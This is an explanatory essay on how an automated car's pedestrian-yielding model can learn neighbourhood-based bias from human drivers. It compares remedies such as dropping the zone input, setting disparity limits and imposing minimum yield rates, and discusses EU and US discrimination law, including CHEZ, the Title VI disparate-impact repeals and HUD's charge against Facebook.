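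But the replacement can carry the bias itself. Suppose drivers treat both groups alike, but yield to 80% of pedestrians at marked crosswalks and 40% at unmarked ones. Zone B is poorer and has fewer markings, so 60% of its crossings are at marked crosswalks, compared with 95% in zone A:

Zone A: 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78%

Zone B: 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 40% = 64%

If both groups in a zone use the same crosswalks, a model that receives the crosswalk marking instead of the zone still has a gap of 9.9 points. The model now responds to markings, and the city decided where to put them. Kahn and colleagues found in Portland that markings can matter a great deal to human drivers.

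Designers should therefore ask whether a feature justifies the car's own behavior as well as whether it explains what drivers do. A speed limit meets this test fairly easily because a faster car needs more distance to stop. A road marking is a weaker reason if the car can detect a pedestrian equally well without one. Missing data can have the same effect as missing road markings. If only well-funded schools share their calendars, the car will slow down only for their pupils.

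### Removing, merging and limiting

The other remedies change how the model uses the zone. The table applies them to the original city, where drivers treat the groups differently, with 100 pedestrians in each zone:

| Remedy | Yields in zone A | Yields in zone B | Gap between groups (points) | Stops per 200 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the zone | 78% | 64% | 9.9 | 142 |
| Remove the zone | 71% | 71% | 0 | 142 |
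| Limit the gap to 2 points | 72.4% | 69.6% | 2.0 | 142 |
| Set a minimum of 75% | 78% | 75% | 2.1 | 153 |

Removing the zone as an input is simple and requires no data about anyone's race or income. It loses nothing useful here because norms do not really differ between the zones. In a real city, it could remove a legitimate difference that no other input captures, such as children playing more often on some streets. The model may also still be able to infer the zone from camera images.

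Merging areas into larger regions is a milder version of the same remedy, and its effect depends on which areas the designers merge. Suppose the city has 40 neighborhoods, half like zone A and half like zone B. Pairing each A-like neighborhood with a B-like one removes the gap, but pairing neighborhoods of the same kind leaves it at 9.9 points. Adjacent neighborhoods often have similar residents, so merging them may achieve little. City and state lines make better boundaries because traffic law can change there.

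Designers can also train the model to be as accurate as possible while keeping the gap below a limit:

minimize prediction error  subject to  | yielding rate for X − yielding rate for Y | ≤ δ

In this city, 82% of X pedestrians and 11% of Y pedestrians cross in zone A, so the gap between the groups is 0.71 times the difference between the zones. Limiting the gap between the groups to 2 points lets the zones differ by up to 2.8 points. If the model minimizes squared error, its values for the two zones are 72.4% and 69.6%. This method works even when designers can't tell which inputs carry the bias, which helps with cameras and large networks.

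However, the model meets the limit partly by yielding less in zone A, which helps nobody who crosses in zone B. Designers should also apply the limit to what the car does rather than to the probabilities. Although the probabilities meet the limit, the planner with the 70% cutoff would still stop only in zone A, a gap of 71 points.

Training with such a limit also requires knowing or estimating each pedestrian's group. A limit on the overall gap treats a gap caused by biased drivers the same as one caused by different speed limits, unless designers apply it separately to each set of streets with the same speed limit.

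### A minimum that no context may lower

A minimum standard lets local data make the car more considerate than a fixed level but never less. With a minimum of 75%, the rate in zone A stays at 78% and the rate in zone B rises from 64% to 75%. The groups then receive:

Group X: (90 × 78% + 20 × 75%) / 110 = 77.5%

Group Y: (10 × 78% + 80 × 75%) / 90 = 75.3%

The gap falls from 9.9 to 2.1 points, about the same as with the disparity limit, and no pedestrian is worse off. If designers apply the minimum before the 70% cutoff, that planner also stops for everyone in both zones. Designers can apply the minimum without group data, although an auditor would need some to check the result.

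With the minimum, cars in zone B stop 11 more times per 100 pedestrians. At 8 seconds a stop, that adds 88 seconds of delay, plus any delay to the cars behind. A minimum of 78% would remove the gap but require 14 extra stops instead of 11, while a minimum of 60% would change nothing. The effect therefore depends on the level, which designers should set from the law and from what pedestrians need, because human drivers' rates already contain the bias.

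Minimums only suit norms where one direction is clearly better for the people at risk. Even yielding isn't always better, since on a road with several lanes, a car that stops may encourage a pedestrian to step in front of another car that doesn't. When an ambulance approaches from behind, the choice between moving left and moving right has no minimum.

For yielding, the most sensible approach seems to be replacing the zone with features that justify the car's own behavior, then adding a minimum in case those features are also biased. A disparity limit is a useful backup for models whose inputs designers can't separate. Whether the law would require any of this depends on the country.

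### Electricity meters out of reach

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015) concerns an electricity company that treated customers differently depending on their district. Gizdova mahala is a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. In 1999 and 2000, the company, CHEZ, mounted all the district's electricity meters on pylons, 6 to 7 m above the ground. In other districts it placed them at 1.70 m, usually on the customer's property.

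Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery there, complained that she couldn't check her meter and believed the company was overcharging her. Under CHEZ's terms, customers could ask in writing for a vehicle with a lifting platform, or pay for a second meter at home. The company said the practice was necessary because people in the district had damaged meters, tampered with them and made illegal connections. It wanted to prevent fraud, protect people from injury and keep the supply reliable.

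The Court distinguished direct from indirect discrimination and said the practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. Several facts suggested that it had, including that CHEZ used the practice only in districts known to be mostly Roma and that in other cases it had blamed Roma customers for most of the damage. If the Bulgarian court presumed discrimination from such facts, CHEZ would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity.

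Indirect discrimination requires no such motive. The Court's tests were:

1. **Disadvantage.** A seemingly neutral practice must disadvantage people of one ethnic origin in particular. The disadvantage does not have to be especially serious.
2. **Aim and evidence.** The company needs a legitimate aim and proof of the problem. The Court accepted the aims, but CHEZ could not simply call the tampering "common knowledge". It had to show how much there had been and why a major risk remained.
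3. **Appropriateness.** The practice must be able to achieve the aim, which high meters probably could.
4. **Necessity.** No less restrictive measure may be adequate. Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission said other companies had returned their meters to a normal height and used different methods against tampering.
5. **Proportionality.** The harm must not outweigh the aim. The practice stigmatized a whole district, although most residents had done nothing wrong.

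The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but indicated that the practice seemed disproportionate. A post by Nikolova's lawyer on EU Law Analysis (2015) adds that another supplier, EVN, had restored normal meters in a different mostly Roma district, where customers paid 95% of charges. This is one side's account, but such a comparison is good evidence of whether a practice is necessary.

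If the same tests applied to yielding, a company that used the zone code would struggle to pass several of them. Smooth traffic is a legitimate aim, but the company would need evidence that yielding less in zone B achieves it. It would also have to explain why a speed limit or a minimum of 75% would not be adequate. The Court ruled that EU law protected Nikolova even though she was not Roma, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbors. By analogy, the 20 pedestrians from group X who cross in zone B could also complain.

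A later case shows that even openly ethnic criteria can lead to a long dispute. *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a Danish law to reduce public family housing in areas defined partly by having more than 50% "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". The Court explained when this may be discrimination, and the cases went back to the Danish courts. Dagmar Schiek, a law professor quoted by Courthouse News, thinks such laws already amount to ethnic discrimination and that the Court should have defined ethnic origin more clearly.

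### The US retreat from disparate impact

In American law, a neutral policy has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The Supreme Court first recognized the theory in a 1971 employment case, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, and it later spread to housing and credit. In April 2025, President Trump signed an order meant to eliminate the theory as far as possible. Agencies must give low priority to enforcing rules that include it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025).

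The most complete change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) removed liability for unintended effects from its Title VI rules in December 2025, and the Department of Transportation (2026) did the same from June 11, 2026. The Labor Department followed on July 2, according to National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026). The Education Department made a similar repeal later that month, according to Walsh and Sawchuk's *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (2026). Because private individuals have been unable to sue over these effects since a 2001 Supreme Court decision (National Law Review, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, 2026), only federal agencies could act on them, and these four have stopped.

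Disparate impact claims survive to a greater extent in housing. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, and a federal agency cannot overrule that decision. In January 2026, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its own rule on them and leaving the question to the courts. National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) describes the three steps in the 2013 version of that rule. First, the plaintiff shows a discriminatory effect. The defendant then shows that the practice is necessary for a legitimate interest. Finally, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. This test is close to the one in CHEZ.

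The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its credit rules in April 2026. *Fair Housing Groups Sue CFPB to Block New Anti-Discrimination Lending Rule* (Kearns, 2026) reports a lawsuit to restore it, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports another.

States can still apply their own laws. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). But the 2025 order also raises the question of whether federal authority overrides state disparate-impact laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

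Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports critics' arguments that the theory presumes illegal discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and that fear of lawsuits keeps businesses from deciding on merit. The first objection has some force in a city where speed limits explain the whole gap, but HUD's second step lets a defendant give that explanation. Catherine Lhamon, a former civil rights official quoted by Walsh and Sawchuk, replies that intentional discrimination is harder to prove. A learned proxy is an extreme example, because a model can reproduce drivers' bias without anyone at the company intending it. A law that covers only intentional discrimination would probably not cover that bias, unless the company knew about the gap and kept it for a discriminatory reason.

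The 2025 order also claims that disparate-impact liability "all but requires individuals and businesses to consider race", as the Department of Transportation quotes it. The disparity limit is the remedy above most open to this complaint, because training with it uses each person's group. An American company might therefore see less legal risk in a minimum that applies to everyone.

### A line drawn around a neighborhood

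In 2019, HUD charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act through its ad-targeting tools. HUD alleged that advertisers could exclude people by drawing a red line around their neighborhoods on a map. The agency's earlier complaint had treated excluding ZIP codes with mostly minority residents as discrimination by race and color, according to NLIHC's *HUD Files Housing Discrimination Complaint against Facebook*. HUD's secretary, Ben Carson, accused the company of discriminating against people based on "who they are and where they live", as quoted in WHYY's *Housing Department slaps Facebook with discrimination charge*.

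The charge is an accusation, not a ruling, but it is relevant to geofences because it treated a map boundary as a possible means of racial discrimination. A robotaxi company that excluded a mostly Black neighborhood from its service area would be doing something similar, although the Fair Housing Act would not normally apply because the company would be withholding rides rather than housing.

### Which of these rules reach a car

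None of these cases involved driving, so their application to a vehicle is largely untested:

| Rule | Where it could apply | What is uncertain or missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU race equality directive (the law in CHEZ) | Access to a robotaxi or delivery service | Whether a pedestrian counts as someone receiving a service |
| Title VI | A transit agency that runs automated shuttles with federal money | Proof of intent; private fleets without federal money are outside it |
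| US housing, credit and employment laws | Advertisements, loans and jobs | They do not cover how a car drives |
| State civil rights laws | Depends on the state | Whether they cover road users, and whether effects are enough |

Pedestrians are the hardest case because the EU directive covers goods and services available to the public, and a person crossing the road is not buying a ride. A lawyer could argue that the car's conduct is part of the service, and the Court has said that the directive's scope cannot be defined restrictively. But extending it from customers to people the car passes in the street would be a considerable step. Title VI raises a similar question about whether a pedestrian takes part in a transit program.

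Neither rule covers discrimination based on low income, so residents of a poorer district could rely on them only if they also differed in race or ethnic origin. National law can go further. Bulgaria's also covers a person's "personal situation", and the anti-discrimination commission at one point relied on this because of where Nikolova's shop was.

Traffic law applies to a car much more directly than discrimination law does. Where traffic law requires drivers to yield, a yield rate of 64% or 75% is too low in any district. Discrimination law would matter mainly for courtesy that traffic law doesn't require, such as stopping for someone who is still at the curb.

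### Is local practice a sufficient justification?

A company could defend the lower rate in zone B by saying that its cars drive the way people there do. The best argument for this is predictability, because if drivers in zone B rarely stop, a car that does may surprise the driver behind and cause a collision. Similarly, the "Pittsburgh left" only works if both drivers expect it, so a car that ignored it could cause confusion. Communities also have a reasonable claim to their own customs, which a company in another city may understand poorly.

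The opposing argument is that a habit among drivers may not be a community norm. Pedestrians belong to the community too, and many of those in zone B presumably want cars to stop. Nobody demands that drivers stop less often for group Y. A fleet could also prolong the habit, because later models would learn from records that include the fleet's own trips.

Local practice seems to be sufficient justification for customs that coordinate traffic and impose no special burden on one group. Where a practice disadvantages a group, it is better to require the company to prove that the practice serves safety or traffic flow. The Court likewise required CHEZ to prove its claims rather than rely on common knowledge about a district.

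A company could use its fleet to test the claim about collisions. Suppose the driver behind brakes hard in 1% of stops on streets where other cars usually yield. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 2% in zone B, the company would need about 2,300 stops in each place. If it found a real increase, it could look for a remedy that doesn't make pedestrians wait, such as having its cars slow down earlier to give the driver behind more warning.
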